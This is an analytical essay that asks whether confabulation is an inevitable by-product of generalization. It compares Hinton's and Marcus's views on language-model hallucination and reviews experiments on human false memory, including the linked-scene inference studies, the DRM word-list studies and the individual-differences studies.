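# Is confabulation the unavoidable price of generalization in minds and models?

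## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Confabulation means presenting a false memory or statement as true without intending to deceive. The word comes from psychiatry, where doctors use it for certain patients with brain damage. In a wider sense, it also covers the memory errors of healthy people and the false statements of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to one account, all these errors come from generalization, the ability to handle new cases by filling gaps with patterns learned from other cases. The filled-in details are sometimes wrong. If the account is right, generalization makes confabulation unavoidable, and a developer who trained confabulation out of a language model would also train out what makes the model useful.

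John Dean's testimony to the Senate's Watergate committee in 1973 is a well-documented human case. In footage from the WPA Film Library, Dean, former counsel to President Richard Nixon, tells the senators that on March 13 he put the cost of continuing demands for money at $1 million, and that Nixon called this "certainly no problem to raise." Nixon had been taping his conversations. Brown Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) point out that the million-dollar conversation took place at a different meeting, on March 21, and that Nixon's words were only similar ("you could get a million dollars"). In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the transcripts and found it basically accurate but systematically distorted. Dean tended to recall his own part as more central than it was, and he remembered even the gist of conversations poorly unless he had rehearsed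 it or heard it many times.

The machine case comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year (2001) right. One answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed the degree at MIT in 2007. Another invented a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Like Dean's date, these answers are specific and fit the question well, but unlike his, they have no obvious origin in some other event.

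### Patients, healthy people and models

Clinical confabulation is confabulation caused by brain damage or disease. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives its older nickname, "honest lying", since patients believe what they say. Doctors report it most often in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and also see it in Alzheimer's disease and after head injuries. Most of the disorders that cause it involve damage to the lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex. Some patients confabulate spontaneously, and others do so when questioned. If asked who the forty-fourth president was, a patient in the second group gives a wrong name where a healthy person would say "I don't know." Patients who are contradicted may confabulate further to explain their first story.

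A false memory, by contrast, is a healthy person's report of something they did not experience, or did not experience in that setting, such as Dean's misdated conversation. People can hold false memories without any vivid sense of remembering. In "lost in the mall" experiments, researchers try to persuade adults that they once got lost in a shopping centre as children. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* reviews a study in which trained coders counted 35% of participants' accounts as full or partial memories. Only 14% of participants themselves reported a memory, though 52% believed that the event had happened. Healthy people also accept correction much more readily than the patients just described. In *Unringing the bell*, 68% of participants reported a memory or belief of a fabricated event by the end of the procedure. After the researchers explained the deception, the figure fell to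 14%, and three days later it was 12%.

In language models, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as true. It does not come from a brain lesion, and it probably involves no experience of remembering. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) see no evidence that AI systems have conscious awareness. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) hold that language models have no built-in awareness of whether their output is true, but grant that newer ones show some rudimentary self-monitoring. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was accurate. That activity may therefore contain some signal that an answer is wrong even when the model gives it.

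### How a language model comes to answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is large when the model treats real text as nearly impossible. This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but has not been trained as an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers use example answers and rewards for good ones to shape how the model responds. The rewards are often based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

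Generalization means correctly applying what was learned to new cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained in a StarTalk interview (2026) that one could build a system that simply remembered all its data. A neural network instead picks up regularities and extends them to new data, so it can recognize a unicorn without having seen one. By this definition, when a network extends a regularity to a case where it does not hold, the result is an error rather than generalization, even if the network did exactly the same thing as in a case where the regularity holds.

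Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. She can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, and they reprint results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

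A model that always abstained, answering "I don't know" to every question, would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. So a low count of false statements means little unless we also know how many questions the model answered correctly.

### Hinton, Marcus and the word "confabulation"

Hinton thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word. On StarTalk he argued that the brain doesn't store past events in files. Events change the strengths of connections between neurons, and a person remembers by using those connections to construct something plausible. The result is close to the truth for recent events, but for distant ones it mixes right and wrong details, and the person may be equally confident of both. Hinton's example was Dean, who he thinks wasn't lying but building stories that seemed plausible to him given his experience of those meetings. Hinton said chatbots don't store strings of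 words or particular events either, but make them up when asked, so confabulating makes them "more like people, not less like people."

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of this kind of AI, wrote *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* in response to an earlier talk in which Hinton had said that confabulations are "exactly what people do." He gives a fuller reply in *Humans versus Machines*. He argues that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, whereas language models have no egos or financial interests and make errors because they statistically reconstruct likely words without checking facts. He adds that even a close resemblance between human and machine errors would not excuse the machines' errors, because the aim of AI is to build machines that reason reliably.

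Neisser's study gives some support to both Hinton and Marcus. Dean remembered best what he had rehearsed or heard repeatedly, and language models seldom get often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday wrong, which is the sort of parallel Hinton has in mind. But Dean also enlarged his own role, and a model has no self-image to protect, so it lacks that reason to err. Marcus's further claim that language models cannot check their own work is now outdated. De Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, describe systems that look up sources, re-examine their answers step by step or have one model criticize another. On the main point, their position is between Hinton's and Marcus's. They prefer the term "confabulation" for language models, but they see the similarity only in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

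The case for the word "confabulation" is decent but not conclusive. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing, so Smith and colleagues recommend "confabulation" as a term that does not imply consciousness. The term isn't entirely neutral, though, since the clinical definition says that the patient believes the false statement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word in a narrower technical sense, for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as a random number. For example, a model repeatedly asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. This definition explicitly excludes systematic failures of generalization. Someone who uses the word this way could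 therefore accept that models confabulate and still doubt that generalization has much to do with it.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable price"

Beneath the quarrel, Hinton and Marcus agree on something. Marcus writes that the "very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations", which is close to what Hinton says about constructed memory. Yet Marcus also expects that a differently built AI, with facts as basic elements of its design, would do better. He can hold both views because "unavoidable price" runs together three claims:

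- **Shared process:** one process produces both the successes and the errors.
- **Trade-off:** more of one brings more of the other.
- **Impossibility:** no system could have the successes without the errors.

The shared-process claim does not entail the trade-off claim or the impossibility claim. Suppose a learner of English knows only one rule for the past tense, adding "-ed", and applies it to 100 verbs whose past tense she has never heard. If 95 are regular, she gets 95 right, such as "walked", and five wrong, such as "goed". The same process produces the right and wrong forms, so the shared-process claim is true of her. If she then learns the five exceptions, she still forms the other 95 by rule but makes no errors. Her errors fall without any loss of generalization, contrary to the trade-off claim. Because she can now generalize to the unfamiliar regular verbs without getting the exceptions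 wrong, the impossibility claim is also false for this small task.

A trade-off does appear if the story changes so that nobody can tell her which verbs are exceptions and she can adjust only how often she uses the rule. If she stays silent on a random half of the verbs, she gives up 47 or 48 right answers to avoid two or three wrong ones, so successes and errors now rise and fall together. The rule is the same in both versions of the story, but they differ in whether she has any information that separates the cases where it works from the cases where it doesn't. For some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, no pattern provides that information.

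Researchers can test the trade-off claim by measuring whether the people or models that generalize better also make more errors of this kind, and they have studied both patients with memory damage and healthy volunteers. The impossibility claim covers every system, so a single counterexample would disprove it. Kalai and colleagues offer a candidate, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8" and returns "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. This disproves the bare claim that any question-answering system must hallucinate, but the program is a weak counterexample to the claim about generalization. Its calculator handles sums that nobody stored in it, but the program has learned nothing and its range is tiny.

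### The argument, step by step

With these claims apart, the case against training hallucination away looks like this:

1. A language model is useful because it generalizes: it answers correctly in cases that its training text did not contain.
2. The process that produces these correct answers also produces plausible false ones.
3. No training can stop the process from producing false answers without also costing the model correct ones.
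4. No training can make the model hold back its false answers without also making it hold back correct ones.
5. In both cases the loss is so large that the model would no longer be useful.
6. So hallucination cannot be trained away.

Premise 2 is the shared-process claim, and premises 3 and 4 locate the trade-off in different places. The conclusion is about language models and how they are trained. It does not require the impossibility claim, so someone like Marcus could fully accept it and still hope for a different kind of machine.

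Premises 3 and 4 are separate because a speaker can produce a false candidate without asserting it. A candidate is an answer that comes up, and asserting it means presenting it as true. De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" in human memory that checks whether a candidate fits with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task at hand. When the editor is impaired, the person asserts candidates without this check and confabulates. On this view, a patient may produce no more false candidates than anyone else.

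Healthy people can keep a false memory even after they have largely stopped believing it. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, participants watched doctored video clips that seemed to prove they had performed certain actions. When the experimenters revealed the trick a few hours later, participants' belief in the actions dropped substantially, but they still had images of them that felt much like genuine memories.

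When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 was allowed to abstain but gave three different dates. At least two had to be wrong, so in this case comparing the answers was enough to reveal an error without looking anything up. Kalai and colleagues accept something close to premise 3 for base models, which by their analysis will make errors even if the training text contains none. But they reject the conclusion because they regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, and a model can learn to say "I don't know" through post-training.

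The argument fails without premise 5, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a check held back 90 of every 100 false answers and three of every 100 correct ones. Premise 4 would still be strictly true, because the check holds back some correct answers. But most users would accept that tradeoff, and a proof that the loss can never be exactly zero would give them no reason to reject it.

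## How a correct inference can create a false memory

In *The Abstraction of Linguistic Ideas*, Bransford and Franks (1971) split a short story into four ideas: ants were in the kitchen, they ate the jelly, the jelly was sweet, and the jelly was on the table. Students heard sentences containing one, two or three of these ideas, mixed with sentences from other stories. On a later test, they were most confident of having heard a sentence that combined all four, which they had never heard. They rejected sentences that mixed ideas from different stories. The students had apparently remembered the situation rather than the wording, and they mistook a sentence that described the situation well for one they had heard.

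The combined sentence was true of the story, and the students were wrong only about where it came from. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for deciding whether a remembered item came from a particular event, another event or one's own inference. John Dean made a similar mistake when he attributed a conversation to the wrong meeting.

Schacter and Addis (2007) account for such errors within a wider theory, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. It applies the shared-process claim to human episodic memory, the memory for particular past experiences. They propose that people use the same processes to remember past events and to imagine new ones. To imagine next week's dinner at a friend's new flat, for example, a person can take the friend from one occasion, the flat from another and the food from a third. They argue that the flexibility that lets people combine details in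 this way also lets them mix up two past events when remembering.

To test it, a researcher needs a task in which people reach a right answer by recombining events, and a way to check whether recombining them leaves errors in memory. When Carpenter and Schacter wrote *Flexible Retrieval* (2017), they knew of no earlier study that had tried this. They wanted people to connect events that general knowledge does not connect, so sentences about ants and jelly were unsuitable, because listeners can connect those through what they already know about ants and food.

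### Two scenes and one toy truck

The experiment used associative inference, in which people who have seen A with B and B with C link A with C. In one picture, a man (A) is with a toy truck (B) in a room with a white couch. In a later picture, a boy (C) is with the same truck in a room with a brown couch. The man and the boy never appear together, but the truck connects them. Participants studied 24 such sets and some unconnected pictures, with ten seconds for each picture. They knew they had to learn the pairs, the indirect links and the backgrounds.

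A day later, participants took two kinds of test. In the inference test, they saw the man above two other people and chose which of the two was linked to him through a shared object. Both people had appeared the day before, so participants couldn't find the answer by picking the familiar face. In the detail test, they saw the man and answered questions such as what colour the couch was. The options were white (correct), brown (from the boy's scene) and grey (from neither scene). They then said whether they had seen that detail in the first set of pictures, the second set or both, or that they were unsure. Carpenter and Schacter counted a false memory only when someone chose brown and placed it in the man's scene or in both scenes. The detail questions came before the inference test for half of the sets and after it for the other half.

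The order of the tests matters because participants can make the correct inference in two ways. A participant who sees the boy with the truck may think of the man and store all three together, so the link exists before any test. Or she may store two separate scenes and combine them only when the test asks about the man and the boy. If combining the scenes at the test causes false memories, they should be more common for correct inferences than for failed ones, but only when the detail questions come after the inference test. If storing the scenes together is the cause, false memories should be more common for correct inferences whichever test comes first. If inference has nothing to do with these errors, false memories should be equally common for correct and failed inferences.

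The results fit the idea that people combine the scenes when they are tested. In Experiment 1, which analyzed data from 24 people, participants mistakenly placed a detail from one scene in the other in 27% of cases after a correct inference, compared with 21% after a failed one. When the detail questions came first, the rate for correct inferences was also 21%.

Three further experiments, each with 24 people in the analysis, changed the procedure to rule out other explanations. In Experiment 1, the inference test had only two options and participants got 80% right, so about a quarter of their right answers were probably lucky guesses. Experiment 2 added the option "neither" and lengthened the delay to two days. Experiment 3 put half an hour of unrelated tasks between the inference test and the later detail questions to see whether the effect would fade. In the first three experiments, participants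 answered questions about the original pairs, such as which object went with the man, before the later detail questions. Experiment 4 moved the questions about pairs to the end, so recalling the pairs could not have caused the errors.

The table gives the percentage of detail questions on which participants placed the other scene's detail in the wrong scene.

| Experiment | Before test, inference correct | Before test, inference failed | After test, inference correct | After test, inference failed |
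|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one-day delay | 21 | 22 | 27 | 21 |
| 2: two-day delay, "neither" option | 22 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| 3: half-hour gap before later questions | 22 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| 4: no early questions about pairs | 19 | 23 | 26 | 23 |

Participants sometimes chose the grey couch too, and claimed to have seen it. Across the four experiments, they did this with unrelated details in 14% to 21% of cases, and the rate did not change reliably after a correct inference. So the extra errors came from the linked scene, not from a general tendency to guess carelessly after making an inference.

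### Why the timing points to retrieval

When the detail questions came first, participants in all four experiments made slightly fewer errors about the links they later inferred than about those they later missed. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but all four ran against the storage explanation, which holds that participants merged the two scenes while studying them. If they had, they should have placed the brown couch in the man's room no matter when they were asked, and most often for the links they could infer.

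Carpenter and Schacter also found that participants took longer to make inferences than to recall the original pairs (4.4 seconds against 3.3 in Experiment 1), and took this as a sign that inference involves an extra step of combining the pairs. They do not rule out that people can also merge pairs while learning them. Each picture appeared only once in their experiments, and people who see the same pairs many times have more chances to merge them during learning, so errors might arise then as well.

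The timing of the errors also matters for the trade-off claim. When the detail questions came first, participants answered them without extra errors and still got the inferences right afterwards, so they did not need to confuse the scenes before they could infer a link. Errors rose only after people had made the inference. By the same logic, a witness who writes down what she saw before she reasons about it could have both an accurate record and a sound conclusion, even if her memory later changes.

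It is less clear which part of the inference causes the mix-up. Just having both scenes in mind at once might be enough. Carpenter and Schacter doubt this because they analysed only the sets whose original pairs participants remembered, so both scenes should have come to mind even when the inference failed. This argument is not very strong, because someone can remember on one question that the man had the truck, and on another that the boy had it, without thinking of both scenes when asked about the man and the boy. Not thinking of both may even be why the inference fails. Which part is responsible makes little difference to the shared-process claim, because an inference made at the test requires both recalling the two scenes and combining them.

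### How much a six-point effect can bear

The effect is small compared with the errors that people make anyway. In Experiment 1, participants misplaced 21% of details before a correct inference and 27% after one, so nearly four-fifths of the later errors would probably have occurred without the inference. Much of that 21% may be guessing, given how often people also claimed to have seen details that were in neither scene. The experiments support the view that making inferences adds false memories, but not the much broader view that false memories in general are a by-product of inference.

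The estimate is also uncertain. If the true effect is as large as these experiments suggest, about half a standard deviation, an experiment with 24 people would detect it roughly two times in three. The chance of detecting it in all four experiments would be about one in five. Such a result is not very unusual, but it suggests that the real effect may be somewhat smaller than the published one. The figures for failed inferences are especially uncertain because there were few failures. With 80% of inferences correct, the average participant in Experiment 1 missed only two or three links in each half of the test. In Experiment 4, the gap between correct and failed inferences after the test was only three points.

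In Experiment 1, correct source memory also rose, from 17% before a correct inference to 23% after one. (These figures are not directly comparable with the false-memory rates, since an answer of "both scenes" could count as a false memory but not as a correct one.) This seems to be because people named a source more often. When they had picked the right detail, they said they were unsure of its source 26% of the time before a correct inference and only 12% afterwards. Some of the extra false memories may likewise come from a greater willingness to name a source rather than from a changed memory of the scene. That is probably not the whole explanation, because people did not claim more unrelated details, and correct source memory did not reliably rise in the other three experiments. But if willingness to answer plays even a part, people could correct some of the errors by being more cautious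 about saying "I saw it there."

### The wrong room in the brain

A brain-imaging study gives some evidence that the memory itself changes (Carpenter, Thakral and colleagues, 2021, *Reinstatement of item-specific contextual details during retrieval supports recombination-related false memories*). Participants first saw the rooms without the man, the boy or the truck, while a scanner recorded the pattern of brain activity that each room produced. They then learned the pictures outside the scanner. The next day, back in the scanner, they had six seconds to recall a scene before answering each detail question. The researchers could therefore check whether trying to remember the man's room produced activity resembling the pattern for the boy's room.

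The resemblance to the boy's room was greater after a correct inference than after a failed one, both in the front part of the hippocampus, a structure that binds the elements of an experience together, and in an area of the temporal lobe that responds to objects in their settings. The researchers measured the resemblance against other rooms from the same condition, so a general effect of having made an inference cannot explain it. Among the 23 people in this analysis, those whose temporal-lobe activity shifted most towards the wrong room tended to show the largest rise in false memories (a correlation of 0.51).

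The differences in brain activity were tiny, two or three thousandths on a correlation scale that runs up to 1. When the researchers selected regions by participants' own activity instead of by an anatomical atlas, the pattern was similar but no longer significant. The behavioural effect was also smaller than the original six percentage points. Participants misplaced details in 34% of cases after a correct inference and 31% after a failed one, and the rise from 32% before a correct inference to 34% after it fell just short of significance. This version was harder, with twice as many sets to learn, so guesses may have diluted the effect. Still, the three-point difference is a reason to treat the original six as an upper estimate.

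Carpenter and colleagues note that what counts as an error here could be a sensible inference in another setting. Someone who works out that the man and the boy belong together might conclude that the man's house has both a white couch and a brown one. This counts as a false memory in the experiment because the question is what colour the couch was in one particular picture.

### Older people infer without the extra errors

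Making a correct inference does not appear to increase false memories in everyone. In *Flexible Retrieval Mechanisms Supporting Successful Inference Produce False Memories*, Carpenter and Schacter (2018) gave the test to 24 people aged 65 to 85, whose error rate did not reliably depend on whether they had inferred the link or on when the questions came. A new group of young adults showed the usual pattern, misplacing 31% of details after a correct inference, compared with 25% before one and 22% after a failed one.

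The older people were also a little worse at inference than the young group (61% correct, against 71%), so the researchers also compared them with the young adults who had waited two days in Experiment 2 of the earlier study. That group had a similar inference score (64%) and the same overall rate of source errors as the older group, but the age difference in the effect remained.

The older people made the inference without the extra errors, probably because they had fewer details to mix up. Carpenter and Schacter suggest that they recalled the scenes in less detail and so carried fewer details from one to another. This fits their lower rate of correct source memory, 18% against 26% in the young adults tested after the same delay. Across all the detail questions, the older people also misplaced slightly more details than those young adults (29% against 25%). The study does show that a person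 can infer that the man and the boy belong together without mixing up the couches, but it would be better evidence against a trade-off if the same people had also remembered the couches well. The age difference was only borderline when the delays were equal (p = .050), and Carpenter and Schacter call their explanation tentative until someone repeats the experiment.

One experimenter, Carpenter, collected the data from the older group and both young groups, and all the studies of linked scenes described here come from Schacter's laboratory. This helps keep procedures constant, but repeated success within the series is weaker evidence than success in several independent laboratories would be.

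### Rewards that pass to the wrong person

People transfer more than background details, such as a couch, from one event to another. In three experiments, *False Memories, False Preferences* (Carpenter and Schacter, 2018) replaced those details with money. Participants again learned pairs that shared an object, but now one of the two people in each linked set came with a $2 reward, which participants could earn by remembering everything about that person. Two days later, participants had to say which people had come with a reward.

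Participants wrongly attributed the reward to the other person in the set in 49% of cases after a correct inference, compared with 40% before a correct inference and 37% after a failed one. In the second experiment, some rewards were $2 and others only ten cents. Participants transferred the specific amount more often after a correct inference (28%) than before one (20%) or after a failed one (23%). The object in the middle, which had appeared directly beside the rewarded person, did not gain any further false value from the inference.

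In the third experiment, participants had two and a half seconds to pick the "luckier" of two people, neither of whom had carried a reward. One was indirectly linked to a $2 person and the other to a ten-cent person. Participants picked the one with the $2 link 61% of the time after a correct inference, compared with 52% before a correct inference and 43% after a failed one. Neither of the last two rates differed reliably from chance.

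Outside the laboratory, a preference like this can be useful. Someone who has had good dealings with one member of a family has some reason to expect the same of another. In these experiments, though, the link was a reason to expect the opposite, because only one person in each set ever carried a reward. A participant who noticed that rule and made the correct inference could have used it to avoid the error. Participants instead made the error more often. They had the information needed to tell good transfers from bad ones, like the list of irregular verbs in the earlier example, but apparently did not apply it.

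### Training people to recall details

All of these experiments compare inferences that people happened to get right with ones they got wrong. A stronger test for a shared process is to change the process directly and see whether the benefits and errors both change. Schacter's group has a method for this called an episodic specificity induction. A participant watches a short video of people doing things in a kitchen, then closes her eyes, pictures the setting, the people and the actions, and describes them in as much detail as she can. In earlier studies, people who had just done this gave more detailed accounts of imagined future events, thought of more steps towards solving social problems and came up with more uses for everyday objects.

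Thakral, Madore and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive constructive processes*, tested whether the same training would affect false memories. They used a word-list test in which people hear words such as "candy", "sour" and "honey" and often recall "sweet", which was not on the list. When the training came just before recall, participants falsely recalled the missing words more often in four separate comparisons, by nine or ten percentage points each time (for example, 37% against 27%). They recalled no more of the words they had heard. In principle, the training could have reduced false recall instead, by making people demand a clear memory of each word before writing it down.

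Training had no reliable effect when it came before participants heard the lists, which again suggests that the errors arise during retrieval. Each participant took the recall test twice, with different lists, once after the training and once after a control task. In one experiment the control task was arithmetic, and the difference in false recall was the same size, so the training had raised false recall above an ordinary level. Thakral and colleagues think the training led people to recall more details that they wrongly attached to words they had never heard. They add that this casts some doubt on one of the benefits found in the earlier work, because some of the extra detail in trained people's accounts of their own past may have been wrong.

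The last experiment provides the best evidence on whether there is a trade-off. One group heard the lists once and another heard them three times. With one hearing, the training raised false recall from 22% to 32%. With three, false recall was 18% after the training and 17% without it, while correct recall was 63% after the training and 65% without it. The training barely affected false recall once people had a better memory of the real words to compare their ideas with. The researchers did not measure imagination or problem-solving in these participants, so they did not show that the training's benefits fully remained. But those benefits do not obviously require a poor memory of the list.

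Thakral and colleagues adapted the training from the cognitive interview, which police use to help witnesses remember more. They cite meta-analyses in which the interview produced more accurate details, with a smaller increase in inaccurate ones. An investigator may well accept that trade-off. In the word-list experiments, however, the training increased inaccurate recall without improving accurate recall.

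In *Linking creativity and false memory*, Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021) looked for the same connection by comparing individuals. In the first experiment, 52 people took a word-list test and then had eight minutes to type as many uses for a brick as they could. They also looked for single words that connect three others, as "bath" connects "room", "blood" and "salts". People who thought of more uses tended to falsely recognize more words they had not seen, as did people who found more of the connecting words. The second experiment replicated these findings, and people who thought of more uses also tended to falsely recall more words.

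An older study had linked false recognition to finding connecting words, but not to the uses task. Thakral and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers had scored only how creative the uses were, not how many each person produced. They read their own results as a sign that the same flexible use of memory contributes to both creativity and error. This is plausible, since other researchers have found that patients with memory impairments do worse at tasks like the uses task. But a correlation between people is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes how the same people remember. Someone with a dense network of word associations would probably find more connecting words and also think of "sweet" after hearing "candy" and "honey", whether or not she was recombining past events to do either.

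## Whether people who generalize well misremember more

If more generalization brings more error, people who generalize well should misremember more. The link between creativity and false memory seems to support this, but measuring creativity by how many uses someone can think of for a brick is a doubtful test of generalization, because hardly any use counts as wrong. A better test would score people on new problems that have right answers. It would also measure how well they remember details, because people with good memories may both draw more correct inferences and make fewer memory errors, which could hide a trade-off.

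### The word lists and two explanations of their effect

Most of this research counts false memories using the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure, which James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Participants study lists of words, and every word on a list is closely associated with one missing word, the critical lure. For example, a list containing "candy", "sour" and "honey" leads people to recall "sweet". Participants then either write down the words they remember (a recall test) or go through a mixture of old and new words and say which ones they studied (a recognition test).

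Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996), in *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions*, describe an experiment by Roediger and McDermott in which participants recognized 79% of the studied words and 81% of the lures, and were as confident about the lures as about the studied words. *True and False DRM Memories* mentions a study in which a man read half of the words aloud and a woman read the other half. Participants said which of them had spoken the lure, though neither had.

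The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which offers an explanation for the error. It proposes that people store both a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their meaning. When people can't retrieve the verbatim trace, they rely on the gist, and "sweet" fits the gist of its list.

The other main explanation relies on associations between words. Hearing "candy" and "honey" activates "sweet" in the listener's memory, perhaps strongly enough that she consciously thinks of it. If her source monitoring then fails, she reports it as a word she heard.

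On both accounts, a good memory for details protects against the error, but they suggest different things about generalization. If people extract the gist of a list with the same ability they use to see what several experiences have in common, those with more of this ability should falsely recall "sweet" more often, unless their verbatim traces are also better. If "sweet" instead comes to mind through associations that nearly all English speakers have, skill at generalizing from new experiences may have little to do with the error.

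### Whether different false memories go together

A preliminary question is whether people who make more errors on one memory test also make more on others. Varga, Gaugler and Talarico (2019), in *Are mnemonic failures and benefits two sides of the same coin?*, gave 144 students at two American colleges three recognition tests. One used DRM lists, and another used the sentences about ants and jelly from Bransford and Franks's study, along with three similar stories. For the third, students read pairs of facts such as "Cyanide is found in pips" and "Apple seeds are called pips". They were later asked whether they had read "Apple seeds contain cyanide", which follows from the pair but was not in the material.

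Students wrongly said "old" to 63% of the DRM lures, 88% of the combined sentences and 16% of the combined facts. If one process of combining information caused all three errors, students who often made one error should also have often made the others. But Varga and colleagues found no reliable correlation between any two of the tests. Within each test, students who accepted one lure tended to accept the others, so the tests were measuring some stable difference between people.

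One correlation between the tests remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Students who correctly recognized more of the real sentences about ants and similar topics were also more likely to claim that they had read the combined facts. Varga and colleagues suggest that these students combined the information while reading it, which required a good memory for the parts and made the combined facts feel familiar afterward. The other results are hard to reconcile with another explanation, that some students say "old" more readily than others. That tendency would raise both correct and false recognition, but it should also have led those students to accept more lures on all three tests.

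In the first experiment, every combination counted as an error. In the second, 151 other students judged whether statements were true, so accepting "Apple seeds contain cyanide" counted as a success. Students who did well with the facts did not reliably do well with the sentences. The link between rejecting false sentences and accepting true facts came close to significance but did not reach it, even before correction (p = .06).

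The comparison with scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, is more informative. Students who were better at judging the combined facts true or false had higher scores, but in the first experiment, students who more often mistook combined facts for ones they had read did not. Different students took part in the two experiments, though, so Varga and colleagues could not compare anyone's errors with the same person's successes.

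### A direct test with 202 people

In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested their prediction that people who generalize better have more false memories. They analyzed data from 202 people aged 18 to 28, who each took the tests over two or three sessions of about two hours.

The DRM part used five lists of ten words. After each list, participants did arithmetic for two and a half minutes and then had 45 seconds to type the words they remembered. On average they recalled 2.13 of the five lures.

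Four tasks measured generalization. In the first, participants saw pairs of objects, such as coffee with a blanket and a blanket with cherries, then had to link the coffee with the cherries. In the second, they learned which scenes certain faces "preferred", and the researchers checked whether they assumed that two faces sharing one preference also shared another. In the other two, participants practiced on examples, then sorted new faces into families and new cartoon animals into categories.

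Four other scores measured memory specificity. Participants had to tell pictures they had studied from similar ones (a different hammer, a different cat), pick an object's exact colour on a colour wheel, tell studied faces from new faces that resembled them, and say when they had seen particular faces and scenes together.

| Measure | What it was meant to capture | Correlation with false recall |
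|---|---|---|
| Linking objects through a shared partner | Generalization | −0.16 |
| Extending a preference to a linked face | Generalization | −0.09 |
| Sorting new faces | Generalization | −0.11 |
| Sorting new cartoon animals | Generalization | −0.07 |
| Telling studied pictures from similar ones | Specificity | −0.20 |
| Remembering exact colours | Specificity | −0.21 |
| Telling studied faces from similar ones | Specificity | −0.07 |
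| Remembering when faces and scenes appeared | Specificity | −0.11 |

All eight correlations are negative, meaning that people with higher scores tended to recall fewer lures. When Warner and colleagues averaged each set of four into a combined score, false recall correlated at −0.22 with specificity and at −0.15 with generalization. They had predicted a positive correlation with generalization.

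This does not show that generalizing protects people from false memories. The two combined scores were closely correlated (0.66), as one would expect, because nobody can link the coffee with the cherries without remembering the blanket. A student who slept well and paid attention would also tend to do better on everything. Warner and colleagues therefore used a multiple regression, which estimates how each score relates to false memories among people with the same score on the other. Specificity still predicted fewer false memories, with a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicting a drop of 0.19 standard deviations in false recall. The same rise in generalization predicted a drop of 0.002 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

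Among people with equal specificity, better generalizers did correctly recall more of the words on the lists (a coefficient of 0.17). Warner and colleagues think these people were more likely to notice a list's theme and use it to learn and retrieve the words. If so, they benefited from the gist without recalling the lure more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that false recall is an unavoidable result of extracting the gist.

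### How much the null result can bear

Five lures are too few to measure a person's tendency to false recall well. Warner and colleagues compared people's scores on different parts of the test and estimated its reliability at only 0.47, where 1 is perfect consistency. Noise like this pulls correlations towards zero but does not usually turn a positive one negative. With a perfect measure of false recall, the correlation with specificity would probably have been nearer −0.3 than −0.2. Even allowing for the short test, then, the result counts against the simple version of the trade-off claim, that good generalizers misremember more.

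The regression is less decisive. Specificity and generalization are so strongly correlated that the data contain few people who are high on one and low on the other. Such people would show whether generalization separately increases misremembering. The margin of error on the generalization coefficient is about ±0.18, by a rough calculation from the published correlations. A separate increase nearly as large as the reduction associated with specificity could have gone undetected.

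The DRM lists may also be a poor test of whether people who generalize well misremember more. Someone who recalls "sweet" relies on associations from a lifetime of using English, whereas the generalization tasks required participants to connect things they had only just learned. Varga and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why their DRM results did not fit their other results. A closer test would be to have many people draw inferences from a set of events and then count how often each person mixed up the details of those same events.

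### Why each inference can have a cost when good inferrers do not

Carpenter and Schacter's experiments came close to testing whether people who generalize well misremember more, but they compared inferences instead of people. Memory errors were more common after correct inferences, but that doesn't mean people who make more correct inferences have more false memories.

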